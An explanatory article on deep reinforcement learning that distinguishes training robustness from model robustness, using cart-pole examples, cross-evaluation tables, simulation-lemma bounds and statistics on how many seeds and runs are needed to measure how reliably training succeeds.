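# Training robustness and model robustness in deep reinforcement learning: why small changes in the environment break agents, and what to do about it

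## What can go wrong when the environment changes a little

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network. Researchers have applied it to video games, robot arms, traffic control and the control of plasma in fusion reactors. In much of this research, they have trained and tested agents in one fixed environment, but friction, loads and traffic vary in the real world. Because of small variations like these, training may fail to produce a good agent for some version of the task, or an agent that works well on one version may fail on another.

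Pole balancing is the usual teaching example. A pole is attached to a cart by a free hinge, and the agent keeps it upright by pushing the cart left or right. In *Cart Pole*, from the widely used Gymnasium library of test environments, the agent receives four numbers at each step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes left or right with a fixed force and earns one point per step. The attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. OCaml's *package fehu*, a reimplementation with matching constants, uses a step of 0.02 seconds and sets half the pole's length to 0.5, so the pole is one metre long and a full score means ten seconds of balancing.

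Suppose someone trains an agent to a full score balancing a one-metre pole, then lengthens the pole to 1.2 metres without changing its mass. Can the same training procedure, restarted from scratch with the same settings, produce an agent that balances the longer pole? And can the original agent, unchanged, still balance it? The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. A procedure might train a good agent for each pole even though each agent drops the other's pole, and an old agent might balance a pole on which fresh training happens to fail.

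Lengthening the pole from 1 metre to 1.2 metres changes the physics modestly. By the standard equations of motion, one push on a resting cart with an upright pole changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second at 1 metre and about 0.24 at 1.2 metres. The longer pole also topples more slowly, so the task is if anything easier, just as a broom is easier to balance on a palm than a pencil. But the old agent's timing fits the shorter pole's stronger response, and testing is needed to find out whether the mismatch matters.

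### The training loop, and what "deep" adds

The basic vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes this model as a loop. At each time step the agent receives the state of the environment and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. For the pole, the state is the four readings, the action is a push, and the reward is the point for surviving. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. The cart's position alone would not be enough, because it leaves out which way the cart is rolling.

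Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and linkages. Wear in a joint is therefore a change in the environment, even though the joint is part of the robot.

A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and the return is the total reward collected in it. Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying each by a further factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1:

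G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end, and it gives more weight to earlier rewards. It also affects how serious a failure looks. With γ = 0.99, a policy that balances the pole for all 500 steps has a discounted return of about 99.3, while one that drops it after 250 steps has about 91.9, only 7.5 per cent less. Anyone comparing returns before and after a change therefore needs to know whether they are discounted. Because starting states and other details are partly random, training aims for a high *expected* return, the average over many possible episodes.

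Training adds an outer loop to the interaction. The procedure runs the current policy for a while and records the states, actions and rewards. It then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Q-learning methods do this by adjusting an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected return after taking action a in state s, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. The revised policy then runs in the environment to generate the next batch of data. When training stops, the policy is frozen and ready for use.

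With few states, all of this fits in a table. *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, 1985) divided the possible values of the cart-pole's four readings into 162 regions, and the system had to learn the right push for each. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can take in continuous readings or whole camera images. Adjusting one weight changes the network's output for many states at once. This lets the network handle states it wasn't trained on, but it also means that correcting the output for one state can make it worse for others.

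*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the resulting difficulties. Successive data points depend on one another. The agent's policy determines what data it learns from, so an agent that explores badly may never find the rewards it needs. The network's current estimates also feed into the targets for its next update, so the targets shift during training and approximation errors can compound. Any of these difficulties may cause a training run to fail. The network remains a source of fragility after training because it returns an action for every possible input, including inputs from regions that training never reached, and nothing in the training objective directly constrains those actions.

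### A family of environments

Defining "the same task with a longer pole" precisely requires a family of decision processes. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines such a family. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, gender, location or device. These variables stay constant during a visit, and the site may not know them. The paper calls such background variables the "context". A contextual Markov decision process assigns an ordinary Markov decision process to each context, and all of these share the same states and actions.

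Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, write the family as

(S, A, P_x, R_x, ρ_x), for each x in X.

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P_x gives the probabilities of the next state, R_x gives the rewards, and ρ_x gives the probabilities of the starting states. The subscript marks what may differ with the context x, and X is the set of contexts considered. For the cart-pole, x can be a single number, the length setting. *CARL* (2021), a benchmark that adds adjustable contexts to familiar environments, gives this setting a range of 0.05 to 5. The context can also include gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the force of the push. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) describes a set-up with all five numbers in the context, even though only the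 pole length varies.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) requires the context to stay constant within an episode. This separates context from state. A pole's length, for example, is part of the context because it stays fixed while the pole's angle changes from step to step. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) argues that this requirement is too narrow for real machines, since a robot may step off pavement onto grass or run down its battery during a task.

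The definition leaves open whether the agent receives the context as an input. In the ordinary cart-pole it does not, so the same four readings and the same push can lead to different next states depending on the pole's length. Across the whole family, the readings are therefore no longer a complete state. Biedenkapp gives a toy example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. If both contexts are equally common, a policy that cannot detect the context can do no better than chance, however long it trains. Some failures on a new variant have this cause and can be fixed by giving the policy either the context itself or a memory of the episode so far from which it can infer the context.

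Contexts can alter several things:

- A change in dynamics alters what actions do, as when mass, friction, actuator strength or the delay before a command takes effect is different.
- A change in reward alters what counts as success: if the goal on an empty grid moves from the agent's right to its left, stepping left now pays and stepping right does not, although movement works as before.
- A change in starting state puts the agent somewhere new under the same rules, for instance with the pole already leaning by eight degrees when training always began within three.
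- A change in appearance leaves the underlying process alone and alters only what the agent observes, such as the colours of objects or the angle of a camera.
- A change in other agents, such as a new opponent or teammate, can count as a change in dynamics if one treats the others as part of the environment.

The definition that Cho and colleagues use doesn't account for appearance, which Kirk and colleagues include by letting the observation function depend on the context. Kirk and colleagues leave other agents out of their survey because, they say, the methods for dealing with them are rather different.

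A small change in the environment's settings may have a large effect on the best behaviour. Moving a goal a few squares across a grid can reverse the correct action, while a pole that is 20 per cent longer may need nearly the same pushes as before.

### Training robustness and model robustness

Let π_x be the policy that a training procedure produces on context x. Let J(π_x, x) be its expected return on that context, and J(π_x, x') its expected return on another context x'. Running a policy on a new context with no further training is zero-shot transfer, and Kirk and colleagues also rule out collecting data from the test context beforehand. The generalisation gap is the difference J(π_x, x) − J(π_x, x'). A gap of zero doesn't necessarily mean the policy is good, since a policy that pushes at random may do equally badly on both poles.

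If the two poles have length settings of 0.5 and 0.6, an agent trained from scratch on the longer pole earns a return of J(π_0.6, 0.6), and the old agent, trained on the shorter pole, earns J(π_0.5, 0.6). Both are tested on the longer pole, so only their training differs. A cross-evaluation table lists such returns for every pair of training and test contexts.

Training robustness is how reliably a training procedure produces a good policy on each variant of the environment when it trains on that variant, so it concerns J(π_x, x) as x varies. Model robustness is how well a trained policy with fixed network weights keeps its performance when the environment changes, so it concerns J(π_x, x') as x' moves away from x. Neither term implies anything about worst-case performance, which is what "robust" refers to in the older subfield of robust reinforcement learning.

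Cho and colleagues contrasted "training robustness" with "model robustness" in the first version of their paper, in August 2024. In a later version, they kept the distinction but called the first "training reliability", the ability to train models reliably across tasks, and the second "model reliability (or robustness)", a trained model's resistance to differences between tasks. They classify their own method, which chooses a few contexts to train on, as work on training reliability, but it also needs some model reliability because it covers the remaining contexts by zero-shot transfer.

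Five years earlier, *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) made a similar distinction between reliability during training and reliability after learning. During training, performance can swing within a run, or differ between runs because of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that people choose) or the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). For reliability after learning, the paper looks at how much a fixed policy's score varies over repeated episodes. This does not require any change in the environment, so it is not enough to measure model robustness. It would reveal that an agent drops the one-metre pole one time in ten, but not how the agent would do with a 1.2-metre pole.

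Both concerns go back to at least 1985, when Selfridge and colleagues changed the length and mass of the pole to study how to train a system for a pole that is hard to balance and how a trained system would adjust to unforeseen changes. Their system kept learning after the change, however, whereas a test of model robustness keeps the policy frozen.

### One word for both failures

Many papers use "brittle" for either problem. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents a new training algorithm as a response to the "brittle convergence properties" of existing methods, meaning that training works only after meticulous hyperparameter tuning. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) repeats the phrase in the same sense. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) instead calls many algorithms "brittle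 to even slight environmental changes", and describes agents that fail when the environment does not behave as it did in training. The first kind of brittleness can occur with a single pole that never changes, but the second appears only when the pole differs from the one used in training.

Treating these problems as one leads to bad decisions. Suppose an engineer switches to an algorithm that converges smoothly on the one-metre pole. This removes the brittleness that Haarnoja and colleagues describe, but the resulting agent may still fail on the longer pole. Or suppose the engineer reads that agents are brittle to slight changes and responds by training on a wide mixture of pole lengths. If the training procedure cannot learn one of those lengths even on its own, adding more lengths does not fix that and may make training harder.

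The meaning of "brittle" varies between papers and even within one. Kirk and colleagues study how trained policies perform on unseen variants of an environment, but they use "brittle" for sensitivity to hyperparameter tuning and to the choice of task. Cho and colleagues connect brittleness in their abstract with failing to train when the environment changes slightly, but in their introduction they apply it to algorithms "exposed to small variations" in the number of lanes, the weather or the density of traffic. That could mean either that training fails in the changed environment or that an already trained agent does. To tell which failure a paper is about, a reader has to check whether the agent was retrained after the change.

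## Telling a failed training run from a fragile policy

If an agent scores badly on the 1.2-metre pole, training may have failed, the agent may have learnt to balance only the pole it trained on, or the pole may be too long for any agent to balance. Separating these explanations requires the same policy's score on the pole it trained on and other policies' scores on the 1.2-metre pole. A cross-evaluation table provides both.

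### Building the table

The first step is to choose variants, which should cover the range the agent will meet in use, including both ends, and lie close enough together to show where performance starts to fall. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), a paper on moving policies from simulation to real robots, warns that testing on too sparse a set of contexts can lead to choosing the wrong policy. For families too large to train on in full, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group similar variants with a clustering algorithm, train on the real variant nearest the centre of each group, and weight the result by the group's share of the family. With 164 road intersections, this gave reasonably accurate averages once they trained on about half as many variants as the family contained, so the saving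 was modest.

The next step is to run the same training procedure from scratch on each variant with several seeds and keep the policy from every seed. The algorithm, network, number of training steps and tuning effort should be the same for every variant, because otherwise a low score may only reflect a smaller budget. Training robustness is a property of the whole set of policies that the procedure produces, so a single lucky policy reveals little about it. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (2026) works with such a set, made up of the controllers that a fixed procedure produces for one context, for instance across seeds or nearby hyperparameter settings.

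The next step is to freeze the policies and test each one on every variant. With N variants and K seeds, this takes N × K training runs and N² × K tests, so three variants and five seeds need 15 training runs and 45 tests. The tests involve no learning and need far less compute than training, so each one can run for a hundred or more episodes. Giving every policy the same starting states removes one source of luck.

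Finally, scale the returns separately for each test variant:

scaled score = (return − low) / (high − low)

A natural choice for "low" is the return of a policy that acts at random. "High" can be the largest possible return, which is 500 on the cart-pole, or the best return that any method has reached on that variant.

In the table below, each row is a training variant and each column is a test variant. Layouts differ between papers. The heatmaps of Cho and colleagues have training variants on the vertical axis, whereas *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) puts them in the columns.

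### A worked example

This invented table shows scores for three variants, averaged over seeds. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 1 is the highest return possible under the rules.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The diagonal scores (0.95, 0.35 and 0.92) show training robustness. Training worked on A and C, but the policy trained on B scores only 0.35 there. The policies trained on A and C score 0.90 and 0.85 on B, so B is solvable and the low score comes from failed training, not from B being a hard variant.

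The off-diagonal cells show model robustness. The policy trained on A keeps nearly all its performance on B but falls to 0.40 on C. The policy trained on C reaches 0.92 there, so the low score is not due to C being hard. A's policy learnt its own task well but is fragile on C. C's policy is also fragile on A, where it scores 0.45 although 0.95 is attainable.

The policy trained on B never learnt the task, so it had little performance to lose, and its drop of only 0.05 when moved to C is not evidence of robustness. We can judge robustness from a row's off-diagonal cells only if its diagonal cell is high.

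These diagnoses require different fixes. For the failure on B, an engineer should look at the training procedure, including its exploration, learning rate and length. Better training on A is unlikely to help A's policy on C. The engineer could instead use the policy trained on C, or train one on a mixture of variants.

*Zero-Shot Transfer in Imitation Learning* (2023) reports a drop like that of A's policy on C. On one altered version of cart-pole, an agent trained on that version averaged about 450 out of 500 points over 20 episodes, while an agent transferred from another version averaged about 55. The paper reports the best evaluation score from each training run, which inflates the 450 somewhat but is unlikely to explain a difference of about 395 points.

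### When a policy from elsewhere does better

The reasoning about B holds in general. Let J*(x) be the best expected return that any policy can reach on variant x. If a policy π_y that trained on another variant y beats the policy π_x that trained on x, then

J*(x) ≥ J(π_y, x) > J(π_x, x).

A better policy for x exists, and training on x missed it. We can conclude this without knowing why training failed or what the best possible score is, but only if the two policies have the same inputs and the same kind of network. If π_y also received the pole's length as an input, for example, training on x might have missed its behaviour only because the network there could not express it. The size of the difference also matters, because 0.90 against 0.35 is a failure, while 0.94 against 0.92 may be noise.

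Published tables contain clear cases of failed training. In *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm) in 20 versions of several simulated tasks and tested 20 policies in all of them. In one task, a charged spaceship has to cross a room and leave by a door while two fixed charges deflect it. The reward comes at the end and shrinks exponentially with the distance to the door. Three of the 20 policies score 0.00 in every version, so their generalisation gap is zero. In every version, at least one other policy scores 0.92 or more, so a good solution existed wherever those three trained, and training didn't find it. The paper presents the tables as evidence that policies transfer poorly, but these three rows are evidence of failed training.

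The shortfall can also be partial. In another of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot walks in wind from different directions. Policy 1 averages 598 in environment 1, where it presumably trained. It did learn something, but it earns about a third less there than policy 5, which came from another environment and averages 935.

Rusu and colleagues found a performance difference that training budget and tuning cannot easily explain. They trained agents on 72 variants of three Atari games, with 200 million steps and a separate hyperparameter search for each variant. On several "Timed Breakout" variants, policies trained on the default version of *Breakout* did better than policies trained on the variants themselves, although the paper describes the transition dynamics as identical and the display as differing only in showing the time instead of the score. These were exceptions, since on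 most variants the policy from the default game earned less reward than the one trained on the variant. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) reports similar exceptions, and in the traffic and control tasks of Cho and colleagues, well-chosen transferred policies beat per-variant training on average.

The inference is weaker when the agents being compared had different amounts of training. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), agents trained from scratch for 100 million steps on a held-out game level earned no reward in most cases, while an agent trained on a huge range of other tasks scored on such levels immediately. Better policies therefore exist for those levels. But the second agent had far more training in total, so the comparison does not show how well an agent would have done with longer training on the level itself.

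### When nothing does better

Even if no other policy beats π_x on x, training on x may still have failed. Suppose the table had a fourth variant, D, on which every policy scored at most 0.30. D might be so hard that 0.30 is close to the best possible. Or D might be easy, but training on D failed and the policies trained on A, B and C never learnt the behaviour it needs. Telling these two cases apart takes evidence from outside the table, because the policies in it all come from the same algorithm and may share its weaknesses.

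A classical controller is often the easiest way to show that a good policy exists. For the cart-pole, this could be a formula that chooses each push from a weighted sum of the four readings. If it balances the pole on D using only the readings that the agent receives, then a good policy exists and training failed to find it. In traffic signal control, Jayawardana and colleagues compared four deep reinforcement learning methods with a tuned fixed schedule and with "max pressure", which picks the green phase by traffic pressure. Averaged over 164 intersections, both simple controllers beat all four learning methods, even though the learning methods trained separately on each intersection. Better control was therefore possible on at least some of the intersections, though Jayawardana and colleagues warn against treating the result as a verdict on learning for traffic signals.

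A planner, which searches through possible action sequences in a simulator, can serve the same purpose when no good controller is available. Its success is slightly weaker evidence because it can use facts that the agent does not observe, such as the length of the pole. It may therefore find a good sequence of actions that no policy could choose from the agent's observations alone.

Another check is to train for longer. If ten times as many steps raise the score on D from 0.30 to 0.90, the original budget was too small. If the score stays flat, the cause is still unclear, because training can settle on a bad policy. Raileanu and colleagues report that 3 million steps were enough for all their policies to reach a stable return, yet three of the spaceship policies in their table score zero. It can also help to start training on D from a neighbouring variant's policy instead of from scratch.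 If that raises the score, D was learnable and the starting point was the problem.

Any of these checks can prove that a variant is solvable, but a variant that fails them all may still be solvable. Proving that a variant is unsolvable requires an exact solution, which is feasible in small tasks, or a physical argument. On the cart-pole, a push can right a motionless, leaning pole only if the force divided by the total mass exceeds gravity times the tangent of the lean. With a 10-kilogram cart, a 0.1-kilogram pole and a push of 1 newton instead of the usual 10, the limit is about 0.6 degrees. Gymnasium starts the pole at a random lean of up to nearly 3 degrees, so most episodes start in a state from which no policy can recover. Jayawardana and colleagues include this combination in their family of 576 cart-pole variants. All four of their training algorithms struggled on nearly 17 per cent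 of the family, and part of that 17 per cent is probably impossible for any policy.

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers first confirmed that every variant could be solved with the available motor power. One task was to fly a simulated quadcopter through an obstacle course. PPO reached the goal on some courses, but on two of the five it settled into crashing at the same obstacle. These count as training failures because the researchers had already shown that the courses could be completed.

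### How far a small change can move the score

The simulation lemma gives an upper limit on how much a fixed policy's performance can drop when the environment's transition probabilities change slightly but its rewards stay the same. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh on efficient exploration.

Let P and Q be the two sets of probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. Suppose the distance between P and Q is at most ε for every state and action, and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. The discounted return, or value, from any state then lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

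The standard proof, as in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), starts from the fact that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Let r(s) be the policy's expected reward in state s, let u stand for the next state, and let P(u|s) and Q(u|s) be the probabilities of reaching u when the policy acts in s:

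V_P(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(u|s) V_P(u)

V_Q(s) = r(s) + γ Σ Q(u|s) V_Q(u)

Subtracting the second line from the first, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P(u|s) V_Q(u), gives

V_P(s) − V_Q(s) = γ Σ P(u|s) [V_P(u) − V_Q(u)] + γ Σ [P(u|s) − Q(u|s)] V_Q(u).

Let D be the largest difference between V_P and V_Q, in either direction, over all states. The first sum is an average of such differences, so the first term is at most γD. In the second term, moving a share ε of the probability between states whose values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ) changes the average by at most ε/(1−γ). Therefore

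D ≤ γD + γε/(1−γ), and so D ≤ γε/(1−γ)².

The bound grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), where 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count. One factor comes from the fact that a diversion can happen at any step, and the other from the fact that a single diversion can lose all the reward still to come. An error in the rewards does less harm. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if each reward is off by at most δ, the value moves by at most δ/(1−γ).

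With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100. With ε = 0.01 it is 99, which rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr show that part of the weakness comes from the proof, which lets the same probability go astray again and again. Their tighter bound, for equal rewards, is

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε)),

or about 9.0 for ε = 0.001 and 49.7 for ε = 0.01. No better bound is possible under these assumptions, because a two-state example reaches it exactly. In the first environment, the agent stays for ever in a state that pays 1 per step. In the second, each step carries a probability ε of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. With ε = 0.01, the value falls from 100 to about 50. A change of one per cent in the transition probabilities can therefore halve the return of a fixed policy.

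The best attainable value obeys the same bound, B. The policy that is best under P loses at most B under Q, and the best policy under Q does at least as well, so the best value under Q is at most B below the best value under P. Exchanging P and Q gives the other direction. When ε is tiny, the best attainable value therefore cannot be much lower on the changed variant. Suppose training reaches 95 out of 100 on one variant, and a neighbouring variant differs by ε = 0.001. Some policy must reach at least 85 on the neighbour, so if training there ends at 40, we can conclude without a transfer test that the training run failed.

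The limit for a transferred policy is looser. Lobel and Parr note that a policy optimal in one environment can fall short of the best policy in the other by up to 2B, because its own value may drop by B while the value of the best policy for the new environment rises by B.

All this depends on ε being small, and for many physical tasks it is not. The cart-pole is deterministic, so a given state and push always lead to the same next state. With the longer pole, that next state is slightly different. Each version puts all the probability on a single point, and the two points differ, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, however close the points are. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) makes the same point about continuous states in general. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the simulation lemma gives a bound of 9,900 on a quantity that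 cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's version gives 99, which is also too loose to be useful.

One remedy is to use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability has to move as well as how much of it. When two distributions each put all their probability on a single point, it equals the distance between those points. Suppose the Wasserstein distance is at most W at every step, and the policy's value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. Then the second term in the proof is at most γLW, and the bound becomes γLW/(1−γ). *DeepMDP* (2019) uses bounds of this kind, and *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) proves one for the best attainable long-run average cost.

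The bound now depends on L, the most the value can change per unit of change in the state. The first push gives the longer pole an angular velocity about 0.05 radians per second lower than the shorter one's. Suppose, for illustration, that every step brings a shift of that size. If the value changes by at most 1 point per radian per second, the return can move by about 5 points out of 100. If it can change by 20 points, the bound is 99 and again almost useless. The value can change very steeply near the edge of falling, where a slight difference in speed decides whether the pole can be saved. No general theorem guarantees that a small physical change is harmless to a trained policy, so one has to test the policy under that change.

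### Common misreadings

The most common mistake is to use too few seeds. The 0.35 for B in the worked example could be the average of five runs that all scored about 0.35, or of one run at 0.90 and four at around 0.20. The training procedure needs changing in the first case, but in the second it can already solve B, and an engineer who can run it several times can keep the best policy. Raileanu and colleagues trained five policies per environment, but their spaceship table has only one per row, so each row of zeros might reflect one unlucky run.

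Noise in the tests can also be mistaken for either failure. In the walking-robot table from the same paper, policy 9 averages only 11 in environment 9, presumably the one it trained in, but 238 in environment 8 and 223 in environment 10. Returns in the table mostly change gradually from one environment to the next, so a few bad episodes are a likelier explanation than a real failure in environment 9. Rerunning that cell with more episodes would settle it. The cart-pole agent that averaged 450 in *Zero-Shot Transfer in Imitation Learning* had a standard deviation of 110 over 20 episodes, so its average is uncertain by about 25 points (110 divided by the square root of 20).

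Picking the best policy in a column makes this worse. If 19 transferred policies were equally good and each average were uncertain by 25 points, the highest of the 19 would typically score about 46 points too high. Anyone who finds that a transferred policy beats the local one should therefore test both again on fresh episodes. The diagonal can have the same problem. Rusu and colleagues report the top three agents from each hyperparameter search because they could not run more seeds, and they acknowledge that selecting the maximum may bias the results.

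Unscaled returns can also make a policy look unusually fragile when it is not. In a swimming-robot task from Raileanu and colleagues, policy 5 averages 215 in environment 1 and 16 in environment 11, but the best of all 20 policies gets only 25 in environment 11. Either the highest possible return is much lower there or all the policies fail there.

Scaling can also hide training failures. Dividing each column by the score of the policy trained on that variant makes every diagonal cell 100 per cent, even where training failed. In the worked example, B's policy would score 100 per cent on B and A's policy 257 per cent. Rusu and colleagues scale their results this way, but they publish the raw scores first and stress that the locally trained policies are generally not near-optimal. Scaling each column so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1 has a related flaw, since the best policy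 gets 1 even if every policy is poor.

The last mistake is to compare only generalisation gaps. In the worked example, A's policy drops by 0.05 on B and B's policy drops by 0.05 on C, but A's policy transfers successfully, while B's was already bad before the transfer. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* distinguishes this drop from a second quantity, the best score among policies trained on the test variant minus the transferred policy's score. For B's policy on C, this is 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62, which shows that the policy is bad. For A's policy on B, it is 0.35 − 0.90 = −0.55, and the negative sign shows that training on B failed. Some papers, including that of Cho and colleagues, lose the sign by defining the generalisation gap as an absolute difference. B's policy scores 0.15 higher on A than on B, and an absolute gap would record that improvement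 as a loss of 0.15.

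## Measuring how reliably training succeeds

If a training procedure fails one time in five, training once on each of three variants will still, about half the time, produce a cross-evaluation table with no failures on its diagonal (0.8³ = 0.51). Measuring training robustness therefore requires repeated runs and a predefined rule for which runs count as successes.

### Counting successes

On the cart-pole, a run might count as a success if its policy averages at least 475 of the 500 points over 100 fresh episodes. Where the highest possible return differs between variants, the threshold should apply to the scaled score. An engineer should set the threshold before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to put it just below the worst run. Most training programs save several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at different stages, and picking the one with the best test score makes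 the procedure look more reliable than it is. An engineer can avoid this by using the last checkpoint, or by picking a checkpoint on one set of episodes and testing it on another.

Training scores are a poor substitute for a separate evaluation. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes agents that learnt to reach goals in the same small task, differing only in their random seed. Their success rates in the final evaluation ranged from about 26 to 67 per cent. The best agent in the evaluation had succeeded only 39 per cent of the time in training, while another did better in training (46 per cent) but worse in the evaluation (53 per cent).

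Suppose each run on a variant succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Five runs then all succeed with probability p⁵, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.55. At any lower success rate, five successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Five successes in five runs therefore support only the claim that the success rate is above about 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For n successes in n runs, the limit is 0.05 to the power 1/n:

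| Runs, all successful | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 55% |
| 10 | above 74% |
| 20 | above 86% |
| 29 | above 90% |
| 59 | above 95% |

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that training succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, an engineer needs 59 runs without a failure, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. If one run is allowed to fail, the total rises to 93. The engineer has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the stated confidence too high.

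### Dividing the runs between variants and seeds

Few projects can afford 59 runs on every variant, so they have to trade variants against seeds. Suppose someone draws V variants at random from a large family and trains K seeds on each. Let σ_v be the standard deviation of the variants' true average scores, and σ_s the standard deviation between seeds on the same variant. The variance of the overall average is then

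σ_v²/V + σ_s²/(VK).

For estimating the average over a family of environments, using runs on new variants is better than repeating runs on the same ones. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.2 both between variants and between seeds on the same variant, 50 runs with one seed on each of 50 variants give a standard error of 0.04, while five seeds on each of ten variants give 0.07.

However, one run per variant cannot separate a hard variant from an unlucky seed, and it can miss a bad variant. If 100 variants get one run each and all of them succeed, the average success rate is above 97 per cent, yet training on one of the variants may still fail half the time. A sensible compromise is to train once on every variant, then add seeds where the first score was low or where failure would be serious. The estimate for those variants should use only the new seeds, because some of the low first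 scores may have been due to bad luck.

Testing on few variants can also rank the wrong training method first. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms for offline learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data without acting in the environment. The full continuous-control comparison covered 57 datasets. When only ten of these were drawn at random, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about 25 per cent of the time, and with 20 datasets this fell to about 15 per cent. The datasets came from many tasks, so the figures for variants of a single task may well be lower.

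### Summarising the runs

The share of successful runs doesn't measure how good the successes were or how bad the failures were, so other figures are needed too. One common choice is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) favoured it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, partly because it needs fewer runs than the median to reach the same precision.

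In an invented example, eight runs score 0.05, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.98. Their mean is 0.83 and their interquartile mean is 0.94. The interquartile mean describes a typical run well, but it would be the same if the lowest score were 0.90. Up to a quarter of the runs can fail completely without lowering it much. This may be an advantage when comparing algorithms on a benchmark, but it makes the measure unsuitable for estimating how often training fails, because it leaves out the lowest-scoring runs.

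Rare failures are a problem because they are easy to miss. In a university lecture, *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu (2024) describes a deep Q-learning agent that did badly in about 5 per cent of runs on a simple task called PuddleWorld. Someone who trains this agent five times has a 77 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and with 30 runs the chance is still 21 per cent. Anyone reporting an interquartile mean for training robustness should therefore also report the share of successful runs and the lowest scores.

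A performance profile shows all of this in one curve. For each possible score, it gives the share of runs that reached at least that score. In the example, the curve is at 100 per cent for a score of 0.05, 88 per cent for 0.90 and 50 per cent for 0.95. If one procedure's curve lies above another's at every score, the first procedure is better whatever the threshold for success. Jayawardana and colleagues recommend drawing such curves across the variants of a task to show how many variants a method does badly on. With several seeds per variant, a second curve drawn from each variant's worst run is also useful, because pooling all the runs hides whether the failures are spread out or concentrated on a few variants.

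Each summary also needs a confidence interval, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing it with the stratified bootstrap. A program draws a new sample from the existing runs, allowing repeats and keeping the number of runs for each task the same, then recomputes the summary. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The method only reuses existing runs, and Agarwal and colleagues found its intervals too narrow with three runs per task.

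### How far the seed can move a result

Reinforcement learning researchers began to take this problem seriously after Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested popular algorithms on simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). Results could depend considerably on the seed, the hyperparameters, the reward scale, the environment's dynamics and even whose code they used. In their best-known demonstration, they ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

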